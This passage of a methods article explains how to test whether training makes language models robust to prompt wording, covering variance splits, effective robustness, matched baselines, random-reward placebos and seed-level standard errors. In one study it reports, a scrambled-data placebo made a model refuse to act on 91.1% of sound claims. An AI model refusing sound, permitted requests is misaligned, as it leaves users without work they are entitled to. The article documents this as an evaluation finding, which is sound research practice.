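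Because the score is a share, it can be high for a model that rarely fails. Suppose a model answers 100 questions under four wordings each and makes four mistakes, each on a different question. It is 99% accurate, with V<sub>prompt</sub> = 0.0075 and V = 0.0099, so its brittleness is 76%. The model in the table has a slightly lower brittleness, although its V<sub>prompt</sub> is about 22 times larger. Romanou and colleagues suspect a related saturation effect on MMLU and GPQA, two benchmarks where perturbations account for over half the variance. Testers who compare a trained model with its baseline should therefore report V<sub>prompt</sub> as well as the share. The model that always answers "A" has a V<sub>prompt</sub> of zero if the options stay in place.

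A further problem is that language models often choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer in one run and a wrong one in the next. The full formula has a third term for this:

V = V<sub>item</sub> + V<sub>wording</sub> + V<sub>run</sub>.

V<sub>wording</sub> is the variance between wordings after averaging over many runs, and V<sub>run</sub> is the variance between runs of an identical prompt. One run per prompt is not enough to separate them. A model that guessed questions 2 and 3 by coin toss, whatever the wording, could have produced the table above, and the formula would still put V<sub>prompt</sub> at 1/6 even though wording had no effect. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so they describe their figure as an upper bound on the variance that perturbations alone cause.

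Repeated runs solve this problem. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the third term prediction noise and notes that testers can measure it by drawing new answers to the same question. This matters when testing a training method, because a method that only makes a model's answers less random will lower V<sub>prompt</sub> even if the effect of wording stays the same.

### Effective and relative robustness

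In the invented example from the first section, rewording the prompts lowered the baseline's score from 80% to 64% and the trained model's from 88% to 76%. The variance split does not show what an ordinary model that scored 88% on the clean prompts would have scored on the reworded ones.

Taori and colleagues devised a measure for this in 2020, for image classifiers. They plotted the accuracy of 78 standard models on the usual test images against their accuracy on changed images and fitted a line. The line gives β(C), the expected score on changed inputs for an ordinary model with clean score C. With R for the actual score on changed inputs, they define two quantities:

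- effective robustness: ρ = R − β(C)
- relative robustness: τ = R<sub>trained</sub> − R<sub>baseline</sub>.

Effective robustness is what remains after accounting for clean accuracy. Relative robustness is the plain gain on changed inputs, whatever its cause.

Taori and colleagues argue that a useful method needs both effective and relative robustness. A method that only improves general accuracy will have positive relative robustness and no effective robustness. A method can also have positive effective robustness and negative relative robustness. In a test on neighbouring video frames, image models trained to resist deliberately misleading inputs scored on average 6.7 points higher than their low clean accuracy predicted. But they scored on average 8.5 points lower on the changed images than comparable models without that training, so users would have been better off with the ordinary models.

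To apply this to the invented example, the scores have to go onto the scale on which researchers usually fit the line. The log-odds of a score p are ln(p / (1 − p)). A score of 80% means four right answers for every wrong one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. On this scale the drops are

- baseline: 1.39 − 0.58 = 0.81
- trained model: 1.99 − 1.15 = 0.84.

In log-odds, the trained model loses slightly more than the baseline, so the 4-point gain disappears. If ordinary models follow a line of slope one in log-odds that passes through the baseline, each loses 0.81. A model that scores 88% on clean prompts should then score about 76.5% on reworded prompts, and the trained model scored 76%. The next table adds the alternative method from the first section, which left the model at 70% on clean prompts and 60% on reworded prompts.

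| | Clean prompts | Reworded prompts | Predicted reworded score | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 88% | 76% | 76.5% | −0.5 points | +12 points |
| Alternative method | 70% | 60% | 50.9% | +9.1 points | −4 points |

The first method improves the model but doesn't make it particularly resistant to rewording. The second makes it more resistant but lowers accuracy so much that the original model is preferable.

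### Percentage points or log-odds

If a gain disappears on another scale, readers may suspect that the tester chose the scale to get the result. The same four percentages lead to different conclusions depending on which of five reasonable scales the tester uses.

| Measure of loss | Baseline | Trained model | Smaller loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 16 | 12 | Trained model |
| Share of the clean score | 20% | 13.6% | Trained model |
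| Growth in errors | × 1.8 | × 2.0 | Baseline |
| Log-odds | 0.81 | 0.84 | Baseline, slightly |
| Probit | 0.483 | 0.469 | Trained model, slightly |

The probit scale uses the normal distribution in place of odds. On this scale, the prediction for the trained model is 75.5%. Its effective robustness is therefore +0.5 points instead of −0.5, and neither figure supports a claim of robustness.

The right scale depends partly on the question. Percentage points suit a developer who wants to know how many correct answers users lose to rewording. The choice matters more when the developer claims that the method did something beyond raising accuracy, because testing that claim requires predicting what higher accuracy alone would do, and each scale implies a different prediction. If rewording ruined the same share of questions for every model, all models would lose the same share of their clean score.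 If it multiplied the odds of a right answer by the same factor for every model, they would all lose the same amount in log-odds.

Romanou and colleagues report scores for three Qwen 3 models, with and without typing errors. These scores can show which prediction holds for real models.

| Model | Clean prompts | With typing errors | Drop in points | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B | 81.5% | 74.0% | 7.5 | 0.44 |
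| Qwen-8B | 78.5% | 70.0% | 8.5 | 0.45 |
| Qwen-4B | 75.7% | 66.4% | 9.3 | 0.45 |

The largest model looks the most robust in percentage points, but the three models are almost equal in log-odds. Deleting function words lowers the log-odds by 0.31, 0.32 and 0.34, which are again closer together than the drops in percentage points. The comparison covers only three models, and the scores are averages over six benchmarks, but within this family log-odds describe the effect of higher accuracy better than percentage points do.

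Older research on image classifiers points the same way. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) found that linear trends were substantially more precise on a probit or log-odds scale, and *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) got its best fit with log-odds. But a good fit doesn't prove that the scale reflects how models fail. In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020), a straight line through raw accuracies already explained 98.8% of the variance. A line with one bend explained 99.7%, almost exactly as much as the probit line. The paper suggests the probit scale's success may be a coincidence.

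The slope matters as much as the scale. With a slope of 0.9 in log-odds, the prediction for the trained model would be 75.4% and its effective robustness +0.6 points. With a slope of 1.1, the figures would be 77.6% and −1.6 points. Testers cannot estimate the slope from one baseline, so they need several ordinary models with different clean scores, which they can make by training the baseline on different amounts of data. They should use those models to choose the scale before they look at the trained model. Log-odds are infinite at 0% and 100%, so the test must be hard enough that every model makes some mistakes.

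The best comparison is with an ordinary model that also scores 88% on clean prompts, because its reworded score can be compared directly with the trained model's 76%, on any scale and without a line. *AgentPerturb* (2026) includes such a pair. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0 on undisturbed tasks from the APEX-Agents benchmark, but Qwen's score fell almost three times as much when the testers disturbed the tasks. Each model attempted only 25 different tasks, so chance may have contributed to the gap. The two models also come from different developers, so the result doesn't show which part of their training made the difference.

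### Which models belong on the line

A fitted line predicts well only for models that resemble the ones used to fit it. In Brittlebench, for example, typing errors lowered Llama-3.3-70B's score from 66.4% to 58.9%, a log-odds drop of 0.32. If its log-odds had dropped as much as the Qwen models' did, it would have scored about 55.8%. Measured against a line fitted to the Qwen models, it would therefore appear to have about 3 points of effective robustness, even though the comparison involved no robustness method. The two model families differ in many ways, any of which could be the cause.

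Most of what researchers know about such lines comes from image classifiers and from question-answering models tested in 2022 or earlier, and the changed inputs were usually new datasets instead of reworded prompts. The lines do not carry over to current language models, but the ways in which they failed are still useful to know.

In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) evaluated over 350 language models on one familiar dataset and 15 unfamiliar ones. Among models with the same accuracy on the familiar dataset, those trained with two methods designed to increase robustness did no better on the unfamiliar datasets than those with ordinary fine-tuning. Models that received only instructions or a few examples in the prompt did much better. The best of these matched the best fine-tuned model on the unfamiliar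 datasets, although it scored more than 10 points lower on the familiar one.

That gap may mean that the prompted models were more robust, or only that the fine-tuned models had an advantage on the dataset they were trained on. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) shows how much this can matter. It compared image models trained on two collections, ImageNet and YFCC. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the clean test, and the result reversed when YFCC was the clean test. In each case, the models that looked more robust had not been trained on the collection used as the clean test. Their clean scores were therefore too low, as were the predictions based on them.

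Their remedy is to predict the score on changed inputs from both clean tests at once. With x and y for the two clean scores,

log-odds of β(x, y) = w<sub>x</sub> · log-odds(x) + w<sub>y</sub> · log-odds(y) + b,

where the weights and the constant b come from a fit to ordinary models. In a similar comparison, this reduced the average effective robustness of one group of models from 3.9 points to 0.6. The same distortion can arise when a training method uses paraphrased questions and the baseline practises on questions in the benchmark's own style. The baseline then has an advantage on clean prompts that disappears on reworded ones, and the method looks more robust than it is.

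Effective robustness can also change during training. Andreassen and colleagues measured pre-trained image models throughout fine-tuning. On one set of changed images, the models rose above the line midway through fine-tuning and returned to it by the end, while both accuracies kept improving. On two other sets, the finished models kept some effective robustness. Comparing a half-trained model with a fully trained one could therefore make unfinished training look like robustness, and a result for one kind of changed input may not hold for another.

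In some cases, the line relating clean accuracy to accuracy on changed inputs bends or slopes downward. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) describes a moon-shaped relation where models can rely on spurious cues, which are features that happen to accompany the right answer in the training data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), Sanyal, Hu and colleagues added wrong labels to training data that contained such cues. Among image models that memorised the wrong labels completely, those with higher clean accuracy did worse on changed images. Larger datasets did not fix this and could make it worse. When training stopped before the models had memorised everything, the usual positive relation remained but was weaker.

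Current evidence on language models is also mixed. Accuracy predicts flip rates very closely when answer options are reordered, but in *AgentPerturb* clean scores were a poor predictor of how much ten frontier models lost under disturbance. Reports of effective robustness should therefore include the plot of ordinary models used to make the prediction, for the specific perturbation tested. If the points show no clear trend, the prediction has no basis, and the only valid comparison is with a baseline that has the same clean score.

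## What a matched baseline has to match

A baseline with the same clean score as the trained model can still differ from it in other ways. Each difference can produce a false robustness gain, so a matched baseline has to eliminate them.

### Seven things to hold equal

| What to hold equal | False gain if it differs |
|---|---|
| Starting model | One model already knew more, or was already closer to the desired behaviour |
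| Training prompts | One model practised on questions closer to the test |
| Number of examples and steps | One model simply had more practice |
| Tuning effort | The developers looked for good settings for their own method and gave the baseline poor ones |
| Output format | One model learned to present answers in the way the scorer expects |
| Decoding settings | One model chose its words less randomly, or had a higher limit on length |
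| Serving settings | One model had a better system prompt (a standing instruction before the user's text) or worked examples in front of the question |

Methods tuned with equal effort can end up with different settings. For example, different losses work best at different learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the weights. Sadrieh and Štefánik searched the same six rates for each of their losses. For one model, the best rate for a loss meant to increase robustness was five times the best rate for the standard loss, so using a single rate for both would have handicapped one of them.

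A baseline can match the number of different examples without matching the number of training steps. If a developer adds four paraphrases of each question, the number of different questions stays the same, but one pass through the data takes five times as many steps. Training the baseline on each original question five times makes both numbers match. For training on documents, the amount of text should be equal too. The target responses should share a style as well as a format.

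### Why the untrained model is a poor baseline

Many papers compare the finished model only with the same model before training. This comparison can credit the method with gains from ordinary fine-tuning, as the code-generation study showed. Sometimes the two models are also tested under different conditions. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models. Most reported significantly lower accuracy for the original model than its developer or standardised evaluations did. In several cases, the original model did better than the trained one when tested properly.

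Chandak and colleagues argue that developers could often get the same improvement without training, by extracting answers from responses more reliably, using the recommended level of randomness, allowing the same output length and putting a few worked examples in the prompt. Some of the official figures used worked examples where the papers had not, so the comparison is not exact. But worked examples require no training, and a method meant to improve reasoning should at least beat them.

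Changing the test prompt alone can raise a model's score as much as a training method does. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* describes a prompt with irrelevant text that, without additional training, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems, by 19.4 points over the default prompt. If training only makes such a model less dependent on a suitable prompt, its score under the default prompt could rise by a similar amount without any new mathematical skill.

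Spread can also make an untrained model look robust when its scores are all low. In tests by Sadrieh and Štefánik, the untrained Llama3.2-1B scored 0.089 out of 1 under its best template and 0.030 under its worst, a spread of 0.059. After ordinary fine-tuning, it scored 0.629 and 0.210, a spread of 0.419. By this measure the model became much less robust, because its spread grew about sevenfold, yet its worst score after fine-tuning was more than twice its best score before.

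The comparison should include the simplest rival method as well as ordinary fine-tuning. A complicated method can beat ordinary fine-tuning and still be a waste of effort if a simple one does just as well.

### Four ways to mix templates and two added losses

Sadrieh and Štefánik included most of these matches when they compared methods for making models less sensitive to prompt wording. They trained on 48 datasets and tested on 11 others whose task types did not occur in training, such as deciding whether one statement follows from another. They took the templates from a public collection and removed by hand any that did not fit or that changed the task. They started from the base versions of four models with about 0.6 to 8 billion weights (Qwen3-0.6B, Llama3.2-1B, Qwen3-8B and Llama3.1-8B), so that earlier instruction training could not affect the results.

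They compared four ways of filling batches, the groups of examples that a model processes before each update of its weights:

- Single template: each dataset has one wording, as in ordinary fine-tuning.
- All shuffled: examples and wordings go into batches at random.
- All in one batch: all the wordings of an example go into the same update.
- One at a time: each batch uses only one template, and the template changes from batch to batch.

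They also tested two methods that add a term to the loss, the number that training reduces. The standard loss is cross-entropy (CE), the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the reference answer.

*Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models* (2024) introduced PPCL, which penalises a model when its output probabilities differ between two wordings of a question. The full loss is

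L = λ<sub>1</sub> CE<sub>original</sub> + λ<sub>2</sub> CE<sub>paraphrase</sub> + λ<sub>3</sub> JS(P, Q).

P and Q are the average probabilities of the output tokens under the two wordings, and the λs are weights, all set to 1 in this study. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their midpoint M = (P + Q)/2:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M).

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 90% under one wording and 50% under the other, with the rest on "no", the divergence is about 0.10.

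CoIN, from *Contrastive Instruction Tuning* (2024), works on the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent a text inside the model. It pulls together the states for two wordings of the same question and pushes apart the states for different questions that share an instruction. If h is the state for a question, h<sup>+</sup> the state for its rewording and h<sub>j</sub><sup>−</sup> the states for other questions, a contrastive loss usually has the form

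L<sub>con</sub> = −ln [ e<sup>s(h, h⁺)/τ</sup> / (e<sup>s(h, h⁺)/τ</sup> + Σ<sub>j</sub> e<sup>s(h, h<sub>j</sub>⁻)/τ</sup>) ].

Here s is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two states point in the same direction, and a small τ makes the loss concentrate on the most similar wrong matches. The full loss is

L = CE + λ L<sub>con</sub>.

In the original method, λ caps the weight of the contrastive term, because too much weight damaged the model's ability to generate text.

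Both added losses need wordings that share the same expected answer, so they can't use every template. Sadrieh and Štefánik therefore trained an extra shuffled arm on the reduced set of templates. Its average scores were within 0.01 of those of the shuffled arm trained on the full set, so the missing templates explain little of the difference between methods.

The table gives the scores under the worst template.

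| Method | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.2-1B | Qwen3-8B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, four worked examples | 0.296 | 0.056 | 0.469 | 0.211 |
| Single template | 0.308 | 0.210 | 0.416 | 0.519 |
| Single template, five epochs | 0.354 | 0.242 | not run | not run |
| All shuffled | 0.406 | 0.310 | 0.485 | 0.458 |
| All in one batch | 0.452 | 0.379 | 0.467 | 0.464 |
| One at a time | 0.449 | 0.363 | 0.462 | 0.493 |
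| PPCL | 0.368 | 0.316 | 0.480 | 0.470 |
| CoIN | 0.392 | 0.302 | 0.480 | 0.530 |

In the Qwen3-8B column, the size of CoIN's advantage depends heavily on the baseline. CoIN scores 0.064 more than ordinary fine-tuning but only 0.011 more than the untrained model with four worked examples, and 0.005 less than simple shuffling. The worked examples came from the test datasets with their correct answers, which favours that baseline, and they add to the computation each request needs. CoIN did have the highest average score, 0.673 against 0.668 for shuffling.

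### What the extra steps explain

On Qwen3-0.6B, using one template per batch raised the worst-template score from 0.308 to 0.449. But the models trained on several templates also went through roughly five times as many steps. Sadrieh and Štefánik therefore trained a control for five epochs, meaning five passes through the data, on a single template. It reached 0.354, so the extra steps account for

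(0.354 − 0.308) / (0.449 − 0.308) = 0.046 / 0.141 = 33%

of the gain. On Llama3.2-1B the same calculation gives

(0.242 − 0.210) / (0.363 − 0.210) = 0.032 / 0.153 = 21%.

This leaves gains of 0.095 and 0.121, most likely caused by the variety of wordings. PPCL does much worse in this comparison. On Qwen3-0.6B it gained 0.060 over the single-template baseline, but the extra steps could account for 0.046 of that. Its average score of 0.521 is almost the same as the control's 0.519.

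The control may understate the effect of more training, because it repeats the same text five times and a model usually learns less from repeated text than from new text. A baseline with five times as many different questions, all in one template, might have come closer to the mixed-template models. Sadrieh and Štefánik ran the control only on the two small models.

On Llama3.1-8B, the result reversed. Every way of mixing templates lowered the worst-template score, from 0.519 to between 0.458 and 0.493, and several of the drops were statistically significant. Only CoIN raised it, to 0.530. Sadrieh and Štefánik suggest that the single-template model was already strong, which left little room for improvement, and that most of the progress came in the first 1,000 steps. These reasons could explain the lack of a gain, but not the loss. The result also depends on how answers are scored. When the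 model ranked a fixed set of answers instead of writing one, PPCL had the best worst-template score.

No method came close to removing the effect of wording. Sadrieh and Štefánik found a remaining gap between the best and worst prompt of 40% to 57% of performance. Averaging their scores over the four models suggests that the single-template baseline is at the top of this range, with a gap of about 56% of its mean score. The other trained methods have gaps of 40% to 47%.

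### Losses that moved their own targets

A method can fail because its added loss has no effect, or because the effect does not carry over to new tasks. To find out which, Sadrieh and Štefánik measured the quantities that PPCL and CoIN penalise.

One test of CoIN compared the similarity of hidden states for two wordings of the same question with the similarity for different questions. At the last token of the answer, where training applied the loss, the difference was 0.74 to 0.79 on the held-out datasets, while no other method exceeded 0.063. At the last token of the prompt, just before the model begins to answer, CoIN's advantage shrank to at most 0.03 on the Qwen models, and on the Llama models it did worse than the best way of mixing templates. CoIN had taught the models to separate questions once the answers were attached, which helps little when a model still has to produce the answer.

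PPCL gave the Llama models the lowest divergence between wordings on new examples from the training datasets, but this advantage disappeared on held-out datasets. For Llama3.2-1B, the divergence was 0.024 on familiar datasets and 0.088 on held-out ones, higher than even the single-template baseline's 0.070. On the Qwen models, Sadrieh found that PPCL did not have the lowest divergence even on familiar datasets. Mixing templates had already reduced these models' divergence by a factor of two to five, so there was little left for the extra loss to remove.

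The researchers also looked at gradients, which give the direction in which each example would change the weights. When all the wordings of an example shared a batch, some of their gradients pointed in opposite directions on 57% to 64% of the weights, and 18% to 20% of the gradients' size cancelled out. Using one template per batch avoids this conflict within an update. But putting all the wordings in one batch gave the highest worst-template scores on both small models, by a small margin. If the conflict does harm, it mainly lowers the score on the best template.

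The researchers tuned the learning rate for every model and loss, but they tuned PPCL's weight only on the two small models and took CoIN's settings from the original paper. They concede that more tuning might narrow the gaps. Both losses clearly changed the quantities they penalise, so poor tuning is unlikely to be the only reason for the weak results. The study also tested only one method of each type, on models of up to 8 billion weights and mostly on tasks with short answers.

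### Rewards from a coin toss

The five-epoch control is a simple placebo because it matches the tested method in the form and amount of training, but repeats the same wordings instead of adding new ones. Reinforcement learning allows a purer placebo, because a developer can keep the whole procedure and assign the rewards at random.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, did this with models that were learning mathematics. Their training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question and compares each answer's reward r<sub>i</sub> with the rest of the group:

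A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive A<sub>i</sub> more likely and answers with a negative A<sub>i</sub> less likely. Normally the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. If a coin toss decides the reward instead, right and wrong answers are equally likely to be rewarded, so A<sub>i</sub> averages zero for both and contains no information about correctness.

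Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 49.4% on MATH-500 and improved under every kind of reward that the researchers tried.

| What training rewarded | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 points |
| The answer that the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 points |
| Selected wrong answers | 24.1 points |
| Random answers | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 points |

The random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct ones. A developer who compared the trained model only with the untrained one would credit all 29.1 points to learning from correct answers, but the comparison with random rewards supports crediting only 7.7. Rewarding the model for putting any answer in a box raised the score by 13.8 points, so the baseline should also match output format. When Shao and colleagues set every reward to zero, which leaves the algorithm nothing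 to learn from, the score did not change.

Random rewards often failed to improve models from the Llama3 and OLMo2 families, and sometimes made them worse. They also had little effect on Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems newer than the model. There, rewarding anything other than correct answers changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and rewarding correct answers worked clearly better.

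Part of the gain came from the model's existing tendency to write Python code in its solutions. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its solutions, although it could not run the code. Its accuracy was 60.9% when it wrote code and 28.0% when it didn't. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of solutions with code to 95.6%. Making the model begin with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy by 15.0 points without any training. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of the Llama models.

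Subtracting the placebo's gain from the full gain assumes that the two effects are additive, which is doubtful here. With correct rewards, the model's use of code rose at first, then fell as it got better at reasoning in ordinary language. Correct rewards may therefore have produced some of the same gain in a different way.

### Why random rewards can help

Shao and colleagues attribute the training signal to clipping, a limit on how far one update can raise a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token at 50% can rise to 60%, but a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. The limit therefore favours whatever the model already tends to write. When the researchers turned clipping off, performance no longer improved reliably, and rose or fell by chance from run to run.

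Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found the opposite. In their runs, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and models often improved without it. They calculate that the ordinary part of the training signal was at least 17 times larger than the correction from clipping. Their own explanation is that stronger models have less to lose from random rewards. If n of G sampled answers are right, random rewards take an expected

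n(G − n) / G

of the learning signal away from the right answers. With 16 samples, that is 4 when 8 are right and 1.75 when 14 are right. The formula also gives 1.75 when only 2 are right, so it favours stronger models only once they get most answers right. In support, Chen and colleagues report that random rewards improved a version of Llama trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model.

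Another explanation is that the model had already been trained on the test problems. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, cite evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, found that training on wrong answers made the correct MATH-500 answers more predictable to the Qwen model while the text as a whole became less predictable. They take this as a sign that training had opened a shortcut to memorised answers. On LiveMathBench, which they used as a clean control, accuracy rose only slightly. Chen and colleagues reply that a smaller Qwen model, possibly also contaminated, gained much less. But they acknowledge that both models behind their improved Llama show signs of contamination, so its gain does not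 rule out memorisation.

Newer experiments suggest that none of these explanations is complete. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took two saved versions of OLMo-2, from just before and just after it began a later stage of pre-training on more carefully selected data. They trained both on the same saved responses with the same random rewards. With responses from the earlier version, the earlier model gained 0.6 points on average and the later one 4.5. With responses from the later version, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7 points. Both models learned from the same answers each time, so rollout quality (how good the sampled answers are) can't explain why the later model gained more. The test problems were synthetic, so memorised answers can't be the whole cause either.

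Mao and colleagues also replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. They conclude that random rewards can bring out abilities that a model already has but does not fully use. Results varied so much between runs that a placebo arm needs repeated seeds as much as the method does.

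The training prompts have to match as well. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) reports that random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B when it trained on 100 mathematics prompts. With 10,000 general chat prompts, the model improved very little on one mathematics benchmark and got worse on another. The two sets of prompts differ in number as well as subject, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a narrow subject from that of frequent repetition. In OLMo 3, random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts instead cut accuracy on a benchmark of school-level word problems from 86% to about 32%.

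Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies and consider the cause of these gains unsettled. They recommend that developers include arms with random rewards and format rewards, test more than one model family, and use benchmarks newer than the model. Of the 46 studies they reviewed that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. A developer can use a placebo without knowing why it works, but needs to run it on the same starting model and prompts as the method, because its effect can change from a large gain to a large loss.

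### When the placebo does harm

If a placebo makes a model worse, almost any method will look good beside it. Yin (2026), in *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists*, trained Qwen2.5-14B to refuse to act on claims that the evidence does not support. The test prompts told the model to act on a statistically flawed analysis without inviting it to evaluate the analysis. The placebo arm received the same training with the pairing between claims and answers scrambled.

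| | Correct refusals of flawed claims | Wrong refusals of sound claims |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 25% | 8.9% |
| Trained model | 100% | 1.1% |
| Placebo | 5% | 91.1% |

The method raises correct refusals by 95 points over the placebo and 75 points over the baseline. Yin had expected the placebo to stay within 10 points of the baseline, but it scored 20 points lower because its scrambled pairs taught the model to reject sound claims. The 75-point gain is therefore the better estimate. The low rate of wrong refusals shows that the trained model did not simply refuse everything.

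The placebo also exposed a fault in the automatic judge, which marked 56.2% of the placebo model's responses to flawed claims as correct. When language models graded the responses in two separate sessions, without knowing which arm they came from, they marked 5% as correct. The 91.1% figure also comes from the automatic judge, so it is less certain than the figures for correct refusals. The method consisted of fine-tuning on examples followed by reinforcement learning, but the model already reached 100% after the fine-tuning, so Yin can't show that the reinforcement learning contributed anything. The test had only 40 flawed claims per arm, and no human experts checked the ratings.

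Developers who test a consistency loss such as PPCL must also choose a placebo. They can pair each prompt with an exact copy of itself, which keeps the form of the training but makes the added loss term zero, provided the model processes both copies identically. Using an unrelated question as the second prompt would instead train the model to respond alike to different questions, so even a method that did nothing could beat that baseline.

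## Random variation between training runs, wordings and questions

Even against a fair baseline or placebo, the 4-point robustness gain in the invented example could be due to random variation between training runs, wordings and questions.

### One model or a training method

A training run depends on random choices, such as the order of the examples and the initial values of any new weights. The seed determines these choices, so two runs that differ only in their seeds produce two different models. For *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained 25 versions of BERT, an early language model, in the same way from different seeds. They released the models so that researchers could tell whether a finding applied to one particular model or to the procedure that produced it.

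A company deploying a finished model needs to know only about that model, so it doesn't need to retrain it. It still needs to test many wordings and questions, because its users will send ones that the testers never tried. A developer who claims that a training method makes models more robust is predicting what will happen when someone else uses the method. To support that claim, the developer needs to train several models with the method and several without it, because one of each is a sample of one per arm, however many questions the models answer.

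*New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, similarly distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on all questions of that kind. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because the choice of questions adds uncertainty to estimates of generalized accuracy.

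### The standard error of a robustness gain

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the value that unlimited testing would give. For a gain averaged over S seeds per arm, T templates and N questions, a simple approximation is

(standard error)² = 2a²/S + b²/T + c²/N,

where

- a is the standard deviation, from one training run to the next, of the drop from the clean score to the reworded score
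- b is the standard deviation of the gain across templates
- c is the standard deviation of the gain across questions.

The first term is doubled because each arm has its own training runs. The arms share templates and questions, so b and c already describe the difference between the arms. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, calculates an evaluation's error in the same way, dividing each variance by the number of items, prompts or judges it is averaged over. Messing's formula also has terms for interactions, such as a wording that confuses a model on only some questions, but no term for training runs.

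Suppose that, in percentage points, a = 2, b = 3 and c = 60. With one seed per arm, 12 templates and 1,000 questions, the squared standard error is 8 + 0.75 + 3.6 = 12.35, so the standard error is 3.5 points. The table applies the formula to the 4-point gain.

| Seeds per arm | Templates | Questions | Standard error | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1,000 | 3.5 points | −2.9 to 10.9 |
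| 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 3.4 points | −2.7 to 10.7 |
| 3 | 12 | 1,000 | 2.6 points | −1.2 to 9.2 |
| 10 | 12 | 4,000 | 1.6 points | 0.9 to 7.1 |

Only the largest design rules out a gain of zero, and even that design would detect a true gain of 4 points in only about 72% of attempts, compared with about 21% for the one-seed designs. The 88 extra templates in the second row barely reduce the total error because differences in wording already contributed little to it. With one seed per arm, variation between training runs alone contributes √8 ≈ 2.8 points of error, which adding templates or questions cannot reduce.

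If the claim is only about these two finished models, the seed term disappears. With 12 templates and 1,000 questions, the standard error is then 2.1 points and the interval runs from −0.1 to 8.1. The same data are almost enough to show that this trained model is more robust than this baseline, but they provide little evidence about the training method.

Testers can calculate c from a single test by working out the gain for each question, or estimate it beforehand. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* found that on many benchmarks, the variance of the difference between two models on a question is close to p(1 − p), where p is one model's accuracy. The baseline's accuracy is 80% on clean prompts and 64% on reworded ones, which gives variances of 0.16 and 0.23. If the two differences are uncorrelated, their variances add up to 0.39, and c is about 62 points. If they are positively correlated,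 c is smaller.

Developers can estimate b by comparing the gains under different templates, but to estimate a they have to train the model again. The value of b could be far above 3 in small models like those of Sadrieh and Štefánik, where scores with the best and worst prompts differed by about half the average score.

### How much training runs differ

Published estimates of the spread between seeds vary widely, and most concern accuracy rather than the drop. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), where AI agents trained a 4-billion-parameter model, the standard deviations over three seeds were mostly between 1 and 3 points, with a maximum of 6.9. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports smaller standard deviations for reinforcement learning on programming problems, at most about 0.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.7 to 1.0 for a 7-billion-parameter model.

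The amount of variation can also differ between methods. On one task in *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026), the method under test had a standard deviation of 7.4 points, while two rival methods had standard deviations of at most 1.6. In such a case, the sum of the two arms' variances should replace 2a² in the formula.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and spent weeks building new training data because accuracy would not improve. They then trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or training recipe they had measured, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down. The usual error bar for a benchmark of that size, ±3.4 points, accounts only for variation from the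 choice of questions.

They also calculated how many seeds a reliable comparison would have needed. To detect a difference Δ in 90% of attempts when the standard deviation between runs is σ, each arm needs about

2 × (3.24 σ/Δ)²

seeds. With their σ of 4.4 points, that is 11 seeds for their largest effect, 6.3 points, and 40 for an effect of 3.2 points. In the invented example, with a = 2 and a gain of 4, it is six seeds, before any allowance for wordings and questions. But three runs give only a rough idea of σ. The 95% interval for their 4.4 points runs from 2.3 to 27.7. A developer with three seeds should therefore not put much trust in the value of a that they produce, and the third row of the table, which treats a as known, is optimistic.

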